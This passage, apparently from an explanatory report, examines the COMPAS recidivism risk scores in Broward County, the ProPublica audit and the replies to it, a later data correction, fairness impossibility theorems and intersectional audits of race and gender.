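| Only high counts as risky | 14% | 5% | 62% | 80% |

They describe the pattern as somewhat different when researchers follow recommended practice. But their tables show the racial gap at both cutoffs and in both kinds of error, which supports ProPublica's central count. The dispute is over whether such a gap amounts to bias.

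Their complaint about the sample is stronger. Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, but ProPublica excluded those people and kept defendants awaiting trial. However, Broward County used the scores mainly before trial, as ProPublica told Northpointe, and an audit of a tool in use has to test it on the people it is used to assess. If the scales do not suit people awaiting trial, the fault lies with whoever supplied or adopted them for that purpose.

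Flores and colleagues also questioned ProPublica's regression because it includes later arrests. When Northpointe raised the same objection, ProPublica fairly described the regression as a check on whether race was related to the score with other differences held constant, not a model for predicting reoffending.

Julia Angwin replied for ProPublica by annotating her critics' paper, and H2O's *Ethics and Governance of AI (Fall 2019)*, a set of online course readings, includes her marked-up copy. In the paper, Flores and colleagues had advised the journalists to report research instead of producing it. They feared ProPublica's article would turn lawmakers against risk scores just as both US parties were willing to reduce imprisonment. They also said they were not promoting COMPAS and did not endorse using risk scores in sentencing.

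### The mistake in the two-year file

ProPublica's error tables were supposed to cover the two years after each defendant was scored. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of records. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Matias Barenstein, a US Federal Trade Commission economist writing in a personal capacity, plotted the defendants by scoring date. He found 998 who were scored after 1 April 2014, all of whom had a new arrest.

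The file had too many reoffenders because of how the reporters selected people. They included everyone they could follow for two years, plus anyone arrested again within two years, even if the records ended before the two years were up. For example, of two people scored on 1 October 2014, eighteen months before the records end, one arrested again in December would be included, while one with no new arrest would be left out. Over nine months of scoring dates, this rule added 998 reoffenders to the 2,253 who belonged in the file, an excess of 44%, but no non-reoffenders scored in the same months.

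Barenstein removed everyone scored after the cutoff, which lowered the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The table gives his results by race.

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Low risk, but a new arrest | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
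| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

Correcting ProPublica's error does not change the false positive rate, which covers only people without a new arrest, because the reporters had selected those people correctly. The false negative rate covers the reoffenders, so it could have changed, but it barely did (37.4% before the correction and 37.3% after, for all defendants). This is because 62% of the extra reoffenders had a higher-risk label, almost the same as the 63% among the rest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction.

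Correcting the data has a larger effect on predictive value, Northpointe's preferred measure. Across all defendants, the higher-risk label was right 52% of the time instead of 61%. The racial gap in predictive value also widened from about 4 points to about 6, so the corrected data are slightly further from the predictive parity that Northpointe claimed. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the problem, and Barenstein observes that some of their figures are inaccurate as a result.

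The correction contradicts one half of ProPublica's reply about totals. Barenstein's figures imply that COMPAS labelled about 57% of Black defendants higher risk, while 43% had a new arrest, a much larger excess than ProPublica had claimed. But they also imply that it labelled about 32% of white defendants higher risk, while 30% had a new arrest, so it no longer appears to have flagged too few of them.

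The correction also makes the tool's yes-or-no predictions look less useful. They were right for 65.8% of defendants in the corrected file, while predicting no new arrest for anyone would have been right for 63.8%. This comparison understates how well the full ten-point scale predicts, since the AUC hardly changes, but it is a reason not to judge COMPAS by overall accuracy.

### Age and the secret formula

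Rudin and colleagues tried to rebuild part of the formula that Northpointe kept secret. Age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that lower a score. So at any given age, the person with the lowest raw score should be someone who was first arrested at that age and has nothing else to raise the score, leaving only the effect of age. According to Northpointe's guide, the formula multiplies age by a fixed weight. If age affected the score only in that way, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line.

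Rudin and colleagues estimate that the raw COMPAS score for general recidivism drops by 0.056 for each year of age until about 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. After they subtracted this effect, adding race as a predictor alongside criminal record reduced the typical error of their best method only from 0.521 to 0.506 on the raw scale. They infer that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, once age and criminal record are known.

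COMPAS may still use proxies for race. None of the methods tried predicted the rest of the score well, and the unexplained part could reflect answers to the questions about work and education that public records do not cover.

Their more telling result is that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. Race and age are correlated in the Broward data, so a rule that treats youth as risky will produce unequal false positive rates even without using race. Many formulas, including simple ones, could therefore produce the gap that ProPublica found.

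Rudin and colleagues argue that the real fault of COMPAS is its secrecy, which hides data-entry mistakes. They say that with more than 100 questions, even a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form. This is slightly overstated, because a form with 137 questions would average 1.4 errors, and about a quarter of forms would have none. But errors on the other three-quarters would still be bad enough to support their point.

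The journal invited replies, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered them one by one in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza wrote for Northpointe that the guide describes the formula informally, for practitioners, and that transformations of variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues responded that the guide prints an equation, and they took the reply as a near-admission that the company does transform age. Northpointe also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and logic, but that access does not extend to the person being scored.

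Northpointe's criticism improved the analysis by Rudin and colleagues on one point. They had counted charges, but the company said that COMPAS counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, the link between the score and criminal history became clearer, which weakens their original claim that the score hardly depends on that history.

The outside commentators were mostly sympathetic but had reservations. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, noted that a judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Sarah Desmarais, whose review of risk tools ProPublica had cited, thought COMPAS was getting too much attention when less flawed alternatives existed. Shawn Bushway warned that scores built on criminal history leave no room for people to change, for example through a re-entry programme. Rudin and colleagues agreed but said reliable data on such programmes rarely exist.

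### Untrained people and a two-variable model

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, tested whether COMPAS predicts recidivism better than people without expertise in criminal justice. For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), they hired workers on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants. The descriptions gave sex, age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Twenty people judged each of 1,000 defendants, and Dressel and Farid took the majority's answer.

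| | Accuracy | False positives, Black | False positives, white | False negatives, Black | False negatives, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 20 people | 67.0% | 37.1% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.3% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% | 40.4% | 25.4% | 30.9% | 47.9% |

The difference in accuracy between COMPAS and the human workers is too small to mean much. The unequal errors across racial groups are more interesting, because workers who did not know anyone's race produced nearly the same pattern as COMPAS. Telling a second group of workers each defendant's race changed the results very little.

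Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. It was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS on the full dataset of 7,214 people.

equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected to the claim that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. The company said the risk model has six, and that most of the questionnaire identifies needs, such as help with addiction. This is a fair correction, but it makes the comparison less unequal without improving COMPAS's accuracy. equivant's other objection was that nobody had tested the two-variable model on outside data. Dressel and Farid had fitted and tested it on different parts of the Broward file, which gives a local model some advantage over a national product.

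In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018) criticized how the experiment tested human prediction. The workers received only relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Holsinger and colleagues said this "loaded the deck", because a judge has to pick the relevant facts out of a real case file and seldom hears how a decision turned out. The experiment also compared COMPAS with the combined vote of 20 people, while individual workers averaged 62.1% accuracy.

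In 2020, Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. On three other datasets, though, the algorithms outperformed the people. The gap was especially large when people got no immediate feedback, and the algorithms also did better when the descriptions contained more information. Untrained people can therefore match a risk score, but probably only under favorable conditions.

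The two-variable model has held up better. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues give a complete rule that a computer found by searching for short ones. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. They do not recommend using it, but they cite several studies in which models this simple predict reoffending about as well as complicated ones. For a county choosing a tool, the accuracy of simple models is a more practical objection to COMPAS than the comparison with Mechanical Turk workers.

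### Arrest is not offending

Every figure so far uses new arrests as the measure of reoffending. If the errors in that measure differ by race, they could distort the comparison between Black and white defendants. If the errors were the same for both groups, the figures would be too high or too low for everyone, but the comparison would be roughly sound.

A hypothetical tool assesses two groups of 100 people. In each group, 50 people commit a new offence, and the tool flags 30 of them and 15 of the other 50, so it treats the groups identically. But police catch 40 of the 50 offenders in the first group and only 20 of the 50 in the second, regardless of what the tool predicted.

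| | True rate in both groups | Arrest data, heavily policed group | Arrest data, lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 35% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 53% | 27% |

Many of the people the tool flags in the lightly policed group reoffend without the police finding out. An auditor with only the arrest data would count most flags in that group as wrong and conclude that the tool is too harsh on it.

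In the arrest data, COMPAS had similar predictive values for Black and white defendants. If Broward's police watched Black residents more closely than white ones, that similarity would mean that a higher-risk label overstated how often Black defendants offended, compared with white defendants. Northpointe's defence and the regressions by Flores and colleagues would then miss this bias. ProPublica would probably have understated the gap in false positive rates, because some white defendants it counted as wrongly flagged had reoffended without being arrested.

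The distortion would be in the opposite direction if police solved fewer crimes in Black neighbourhoods, for instance because they made less effort there or witnesses did not trust them. The arrest data would then miss more offences by Black defendants, making ProPublica's gap too large. Both kinds of policing can exist in the same city, for different offences. Traffic stops and drug searches depend heavily on where officers go, whereas police usually learn of a shooting wherever it happens, although they may not find the person responsible.

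This is a reason to give more weight to the results for violent crime. There, too, the false positive rate was about twice as high for Black defendants, and Flores and colleagues found no significant racial difference in what a score means. But the violent-crime data don't fully solve the problem, because they include far fewer reoffenders and arrests for violence are also an imperfect measure.

The COMPAS score also uses past arrests. Heavier policing of a neighbourhood raises both its residents' scores and their chances of a new arrest, so the score can predict arrests well partly because policing affects both. Flores and colleagues list the reliance on arrests among the limits of their study. Desmarais prefers convictions, as do Rudin and colleagues, but convictions reflect prosecutors' choices and the pressure to plead guilty. Sandra Mayson argues in the law review article *Bias In, Bias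 Out* that the problem is inherent in prediction, since any method that relies on the past will carry past inequality forward. Replacing COMPAS with a judge's intuition would not avoid this problem.

### The data as a benchmark, and a later re-analysis

Machine learning researchers also use ProPublica's file to compare methods for making predictions fairer. Barenstein thought it was perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues criticised researchers for often choosing the file because earlier papers used it, then reporting better fairness scores without considering how arrests, bail and courts work. They argue that measurement errors and bias make such data a poor benchmark, and that an improvement on it is weak evidence of what would happen to defendants.

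Barenstein's discovery illustrates their point. A program trained on the published file learns that 45% of defendants reoffend within two years, when the corrected figure is 36%. It may then look well calibrated in a paper but overstate almost everyone's risk in use. A researcher who knows about the problem can fix it with one line of code.

In *Code Is Law* (2024), Christoph Engel, Lorenz Linhardt and Marcel Schubert examined how COMPAS balances false positives and false negatives for defendants overall, not only between races. They found that it leans towards jailing people who would not have reoffended. Barenstein's corrected totals are consistent with this, with 2,694 people labelled higher risk and 2,253 who had a new arrest.

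Engel and his colleagues proposed a correction that removes most of this lean. It made the predictions more accurate overall and reduced the bias against Black and young defendants, but it slightly increased the risk of releasing someone who commits a new crime before trial. They object that a software company has been setting the balance between innocent defendants and future victims out of sight, when legislators and courts should set it. They do not claim that their own correction strikes the right balance.

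## Why equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict

ProPublica's false positive rates and Northpointe's predictive values come from the same counts, and both are correct. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that the two measures had to disagree, because a tool that wrongly flags some people cannot have both equal predictive values and equal error rates for two groups with different base rates. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic on the four-cell table.

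### One equation from four cells

Take a group of N defendants with base rate p, false negative rate FNR and positive predictive value PPV.

1. Of these defendants, pN have a new arrest and (1 − p)N do not.
2. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of those with a new arrest, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) true positives.
3. Among the people it flags, a share PPV have a new arrest and a share 1 − PPV do not. Each true positive therefore comes with (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives. If PPV is 60%, that is 40 ÷ 60, or two false positives for every three true ones.
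4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate.

N cancels out, which leaves:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds for every four-cell table, whoever or whatever made the predictions. The Broward figures satisfy it.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
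|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| p ÷ (1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product: false positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False positive rate if PPV were 0.61 and FNR 0.35 for both | 44.0% | 27.0% |

The last row describes an imaginary COMPAS whose higher-risk label is right equally often for both races and which misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Its false positive rates still differ by 17 points, entirely because the base rates differ.

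Base rates explain only part of the gap ProPublica found. On their own, they would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.63 times the rate for white defendants (1.059 ÷ 0.649), but the actual ratio was 1.91. The rest of the gap arises because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, though its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants partly offsets this. A tool with predictive parity could have had a smaller gap than COMPAS did, but it could not have had both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

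Any two of predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate can be equal for both races if the third differs. If a county required a predictive value of 61% and a false positive rate of 27% for both races, the tool would have to miss 60% of Black reoffenders and 35% of white ones. If the county instead fixed both error rates at 35% for both races, a higher-risk label would be right for 66% of the Black defendants who received it and 55% of the white ones.

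### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's equation is about a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that stand for probabilities. They asked for three things:

- **Calibration within groups.** Among people with a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome, in each group separately. This is stricter than calibration as defined earlier, which only requires the rate to be the same in both groups.
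- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

The reason is close to the one behind Chouldechova's equation. If a score is calibrated, adding up everyone's scores in a group gives the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Then, per person in the group:

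(1 − p) × *x* + p × *y* = p, so *x* = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − *y*)

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. But at the Broward base rates, if *y* is 0.6 in both groups, *x* is 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants. When base rates differ, both conditions can hold only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, the prediction must be close to perfect or the base rates close to equal. They stress that the result also applies to a human judge who estimates risk, so replacing COMPAS with a person would not avoid the conflict.

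Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, added a measure that ProPublica had used in its reply to Northpointe, the number of people flagged divided by the number who have the outcome. Miconi proved that when base rates differ, making this ratio equal across groups forces differences in both predictive values and error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers every finite checklist of such criteria instead of one fixed combination. It also shows that if a tool's inputs are altered until they look the same for both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, they lose all their power to predict.

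None of these theorems identifies the criterion to give up. That depends on what each one is for.

### Who bears the mistakes

To show why error rates matter, Chouldechova imagines a court that gives everyone labelled low risk the minimum penalty and everyone labelled high risk the maximum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk label added a year in jail, then at the Broward error rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than their white counterparts. Among those who did reoffend, the difference would be 2.4 months.

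In the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) compared defendants charged only with misdemeanours by number of past offences. The gap in false positive rates persisted even among those with few, so it does not come only from defendants with long records or serious charges.

Miconi also treats error rates as the defendant's point of view, and connects the false positive rate to the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer.

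The philosopher Robert Long (2020) denies that the gap is unfair in itself. In *Fairness in machine learning*, he gives the example of a lecturer who marks the papers of two classes with the same rubric. In both classes, 80% of the Bs the lecturer gives are correct, and the other 20% should have been As.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
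| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |

A student in class 2 whose A-quality paper got a B has grounds to complain about the mark. But Long argues that he has no reason to wish he had been in class 1, because the lecturer would have graded the same paper by the same rubric. If nobody in a group has reason to prefer being in the other one, nobody has grounds to complain of unfairness between the groups.

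Long adds that equalizing false positive rates can require odd remedies. If a city gave cash to people at high risk of arrest instead of detaining them, it would have to set a higher risk threshold for Black recipients to equalize the rates.

The argument about the two classes is convincing there but weaker for Broward, because moving to the other class leaves the student's paper unchanged, while a defendant's race may have affected what is in the file. If police made more arrests in Black neighbourhoods for the same conduct, a Black defendant could reasonably think that a white person who had behaved identically would have had a shorter record and a lower score. Long accepts that arrest data may be biased in this way, but he classes the problem as miscalibration and wants officials to correct that directly. He sees the false positive gap as at most a reason to look for a fault, though he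 says it can also matter indirectly when needless detention is so common in one community that the harms compound.

### What a score should mean

Long requires calibration. Suppose that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of a new arrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and that judges, unaware of this, detain everyone who scores 8 or more. A Black defendant with a score of 8 then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant. This is equivalent to openly detaining Black defendants at a lower risk threshold, which almost anyone would call discrimination.

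In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) defends calibration by ruling out the other criteria. He imagines giving people coins, each with a label that truthfully states its chance of landing heads, and then sending the people at random to one of two rooms. The best way to predict whose coin will land heads is to use the label as the score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5. Hedden thinks nobody could call this unfair to the people in either room. He then supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

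| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated and the base rates are equal, but the error rates and predictive value still differ between the groups. The example therefore counts against Northpointe's measure as much as ProPublica's. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, this method is guaranteed to satisfy only calibration within groups, and he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

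Hedden admits that his rooms are unlike races. Nobody has oppressed the people of room B, and the room has no effect on the coin. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues. They argue that predictions can be of morally distinct types, which need different fairness criteria. Hedden's defence is that one case of a fair method with unequal error rates shows that fairness does not always require equal ones. That is logically sound, but it does not settle whether equal error rates matter in a courtroom, where history has shaped the inputs.

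Calibration has critics as well. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen observes that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and sees no clear reason to treat algorithms differently. Hedden and Long themselves say calibration is not sufficient for fairness.

### One threshold for everyone

The decision maker also has to choose a score above which to act. If detaining someone needlessly is *k* times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, the best rule is to detain people whose risk is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). The formula doesn't determine which value of *k* is right. The legal maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person implies a *k* of 10 and a threshold of 91%. Chouldechova cites research that treats a missed reoffender as between 2.6 and more than 15 times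 as bad as a false alarm, which implies thresholds between 28% and about 6%.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that applying the same risk threshold to everyone prevents the most crime for a given number of detentions. They also proved that the best way to equalise false positive rates is to use a different threshold for each race. For example, a court might detain white defendants at a 10% risk and Black defendants only at 20%.

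They estimated the cost with ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants, with arrest for a violent crime within two years as the outcome. They trained their own risk model, without race as an input, and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, the same share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

| Rule | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
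|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates by race | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates by race | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

A single threshold also produced racial disparities. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the choice as a tension between protecting public safety and reducing racial disparity.

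Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimates assume that detention is equally harmful whoever is detained. Long notes that pretrial detention may be worse for Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them regardless of false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also say that their calculation covers only the immediate effects of each decision, and that courts have other options, such as support services for people they release.

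A tool can also equalize false positive rates without helping anyone in the group with the higher rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example where a common threshold of 0.50 produces false positive rates of 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9%, about the same as group A's. The tool then wrongly flags many more people in group B and the same number in group A as before.

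### How the spread of risk distorts error rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also object to comparing false positive rates because the rate depends on both the decision rule and the people it applies to. They simulated two populations with the same average risk, but one had more people at the high end. The same threshold produced more detentions and a higher false positive rate in that population. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A false positive rate averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, but the test for unequal treatment is whether the threshold itself differs. The same problem arises with Hedden's rooms, because room A's coins are mostly clear cases and room B's are all close to even.

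But the spread of scores also depends on how much a tool measures about each group, and someone can manipulate that spread. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of defendants of each race reoffend, and a decision maker wants to release every white defendant. He uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into risk categories of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. Every score is calibrated, but when he applies a 30% threshold to everyone, he detains only Black defendants.

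An auditor who checked calibration and the threshold would find nothing wrong. Comparing false positive rates would show a rate of zero for white defendants and a higher rate for Black defendants. This gap would not prove discrimination, because a tool that does not discriminate can produce one too, but it would give the auditor a reason to examine how the tool uses its inputs. Outsiders cannot fully do this for COMPAS because its formula is secret.

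### Calibrated scores with equal errors

The impossibility theorems concern one output at a time, either a score or a label, but COMPAS produces both. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows that a tool can sometimes have both a calibrated score and a label with equal error rates.

The escape works because a calibrated score only loosely limits the label's predictive value. If a court flags everyone with a risk above 54%, the people it flags in each group must reoffend at a rate above 54%, and the rest must reoffend at a rate below 54%. These rates can differ between groups. In the earlier example with both error rates fixed at 35%, 66% of the Black defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended, compared with 55% of the white defendants given that label. Both rates are above 54%, though the second is only slightly higher.

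Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the Broward scores in three steps:

1. They converted the ten COMPAS scores into probabilities and set the cutoff at 0.54, the lowest risk among defendants whom ProPublica had counted as higher risk. This treats a false positive as 1.17 times as bad as a false negative.
2. They searched for the pair of error rates, the same for both races, that cost the decision maker least while staying within the limits above.
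3. For each race separately, they reassigned some people to new scores so that the label had those error rates and the scores stayed calibrated, changing the scores as little as possible.

The result eliminated the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

The method has considerable drawbacks. Step 3 involves chance, with odds that depend on race, so two defendants of the same race with the same original score can receive different new ones. It would be hard to explain to a defendant why he ended up on the wrong side of the cutoff. The method doesn't achieve predictive parity, since a higher-risk label is right more often for one race than for the other, and the scores still don't meet Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions. It also equalizes error rates at only one cutoff, so a judge who used another would find unequal rates again. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar offer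 a version that covers a narrow range of cutoffs but is somewhat less accurate.

A solution also requires informative data, because one may not exist for a tool that predicts poorly. In one example, a lender uses a national survey with over 1,800 variables to predict who can pay their bills. Equalising the share of creditworthy people who got a loan gave 72.7% for both more and less educated applicants. Leaving out sensitive variables, a common practice, gave 60.3% and 51.8%, and the lender lost more money.

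Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, instead relax the requirement on the score. They propose a weaker condition, Spanning, that every calibrated score meets and that can hold alongside equal error rates even in nontrivial cases.

### How far the conflict binds in practice

A proof that three quantities cannot all be equal does not establish how far apart they must be. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that when slight differences are allowed, many models meet seemingly incompatible criteria. The position paper *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the trade-off was often smaller in practice than the theorems implied.

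Accepting a small gap in each measure can avoid large gaps in error rates, as an example with Broward's base rates shows. Suppose that 64% of Black defendants and 58% of white defendants labeled higher-risk reoffend, and that the tool misses 38% of Black reoffenders and 32% of white ones. Chouldechova's equation then gives false positive rates of 36.9% and 32.0%. All three gaps are six points or less, whereas ProPublica's table has gaps of 4 points in predictive value, 20 in false negative rates and 21 in false positive rates. Whether a tool could reach the figures in this example depends on how well it predicts, and a county would probably need a different threshold for each race.

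In January 2026 Hadi Elzayn and Jacob Goldin worked out the exact size of the conflict for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that:

gaps in error rates + gaps in what a score means = mean squared error × difference in group share

Both kinds of gap are weighted to count most where both groups are well represented. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a new arrest and 0 for none. The last term is the Black share of people with a new arrest minus the Black share of people without one. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". It is zero only in Kleinberg and colleagues' two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates.

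In ProPublica's counts, Black defendants were 66.3% of those with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without one. Across both races, 62% of defendants labeled higher-risk and 32% of those labeled low-risk had a new arrest. If the labels are treated as those probabilities, the mean squared error is 0.226 and the formula gives a budget of 0.026. Differences in error rates account for 56% of the budget, and differences in predictive value account for the other 44%. Two-thirds of that 44% comes from the low-risk label, which was wrong more often for Black defendants. COMPAS was therefore some way from both equal error rates and equal predictive value.

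For predictions of this kind, improving accuracy also improves fairness because it reduces the mean squared error. But COMPAS's two labels reduce that error by only 9% from the 0.249 that would result from giving every defendant the same 47% risk. Later models on the same data have been about as accurate, which suggests that better prediction will not resolve the conflict in Broward any time soon.

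Elzayn and Goldin also trained their own models on the COMPAS data. As they added inputs and the models became more accurate, the total decreased, as expected from the formula. Standard methods for making predictions fairer tended to reduce one gap and widen another, and when they made the predictions less accurate, the total grew. The gaps in the formula can be positive or negative, so a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other, and a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

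The argument so far treats base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) examines what changes when people respond to the rule. It builds on a 2020 result by Jung and colleagues, in which people decide whether to obey the law based on how a court will classify them. If the evidence about each person is equally good in both groups, the rule that minimises crime also has equal error rates, even when the groups offend at different rates. This is because people are deterred by how much offending raises their chance of punishment, which depends on the evidence rather than the base rate. The 2026 paper combines this idea with Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar's separation of scores from decisions. However, the condition about evidence is demanding and would fail wherever police watch one group more closely than the other.

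*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* bases the choice of measure on how the score is used. If a positive result only triggers a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. For detention, it favours equal false positive rates, because a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. For a clinical score read by a doctor who sets one threshold, it favours calibration. By this reasoning, the same COMPAS score could need one test at a bail hearing and another when a probation office decides whom to offer drug treatment.

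*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues for reforms that avoid the choice between measures. Hedden, who disagrees with ProPublica about error rates, similarly suggests that the best response to an unjust result may be to keep the prediction and change how officials use it, or to change the conditions that produced the difference in base rates.

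## Audits that combine gender, race and age

The theorems in the previous section and both original audits compare two groups. An average over all Black defendants or all women can hide large differences between subgroups. Intersectional audits look for these differences by combining race, gender and age. For COMPAS, they still find the racial gap in false positive rates, but they undermine the company's defence of its scores for women.

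### The General Motors case

The argument for such audits comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) criticised American courts for treating race discrimination and sex discrimination as separate problems, an approach she called a "single-axis framework". She argued that this approach protects Black women only where their experience matches that of Black men or white women.

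Her leading example is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976). Five Black women challenged the company's seniority system, under which the newest workers lost their jobs first. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later recession. The court found that the seniority system did not perpetuate past sex discrimination, because General Motors had employed women before 1964, though those women were white. The court then dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. It refused to consider the two claims together, warning that new protected classes formed by "permutation and combination" would open a Pandora's box.

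Crenshaw replies that courts already accept combined claims from white men. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination cannot prove it by race alone if the employer treats white women well, or by sex alone if it treats Black men well. She found no case in which a court had rejected such a claim for combining race and sex. She also notes that some courts did protect Black women as a group.

In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman said the company had passed her over for promotion because of her race and sex. White men held more than 70% of first-level supervisory jobs there, and Black women never held more than 2.2%. But the court would not let her represent all women or all Black workers, so she had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone. Two more promotions would have brought their number up to the expected level, and the court would not infer discrimination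 from so small a shortfall. Software auditors face the same statistical problem, since disparities are harder to prove in smaller subgroups.

Crenshaw's central claim is that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". A statistician would call this an interaction, and ProPublica's regression had no term for one. It estimated one effect for being Black and another for being a woman, so its estimate of how much race multiplied the odds of a higher-risk label was the same for both sexes. If COMPAS had treated Black women in a way that the two effects together did not predict, the regression would not have shown it.

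### How equal averages can hide unequal groups

Suppose a tool assesses four groups, each with 100 people who do not reoffend. The table shows how many of them it wrongly flags.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 30% |
| White | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 30% |
| Both races | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An audit by race alone or by gender alone can show a false positive rate of 30% for every group, even when the tool wrongly flags Black men five times as often as Black women, and white women five times as often as white men.

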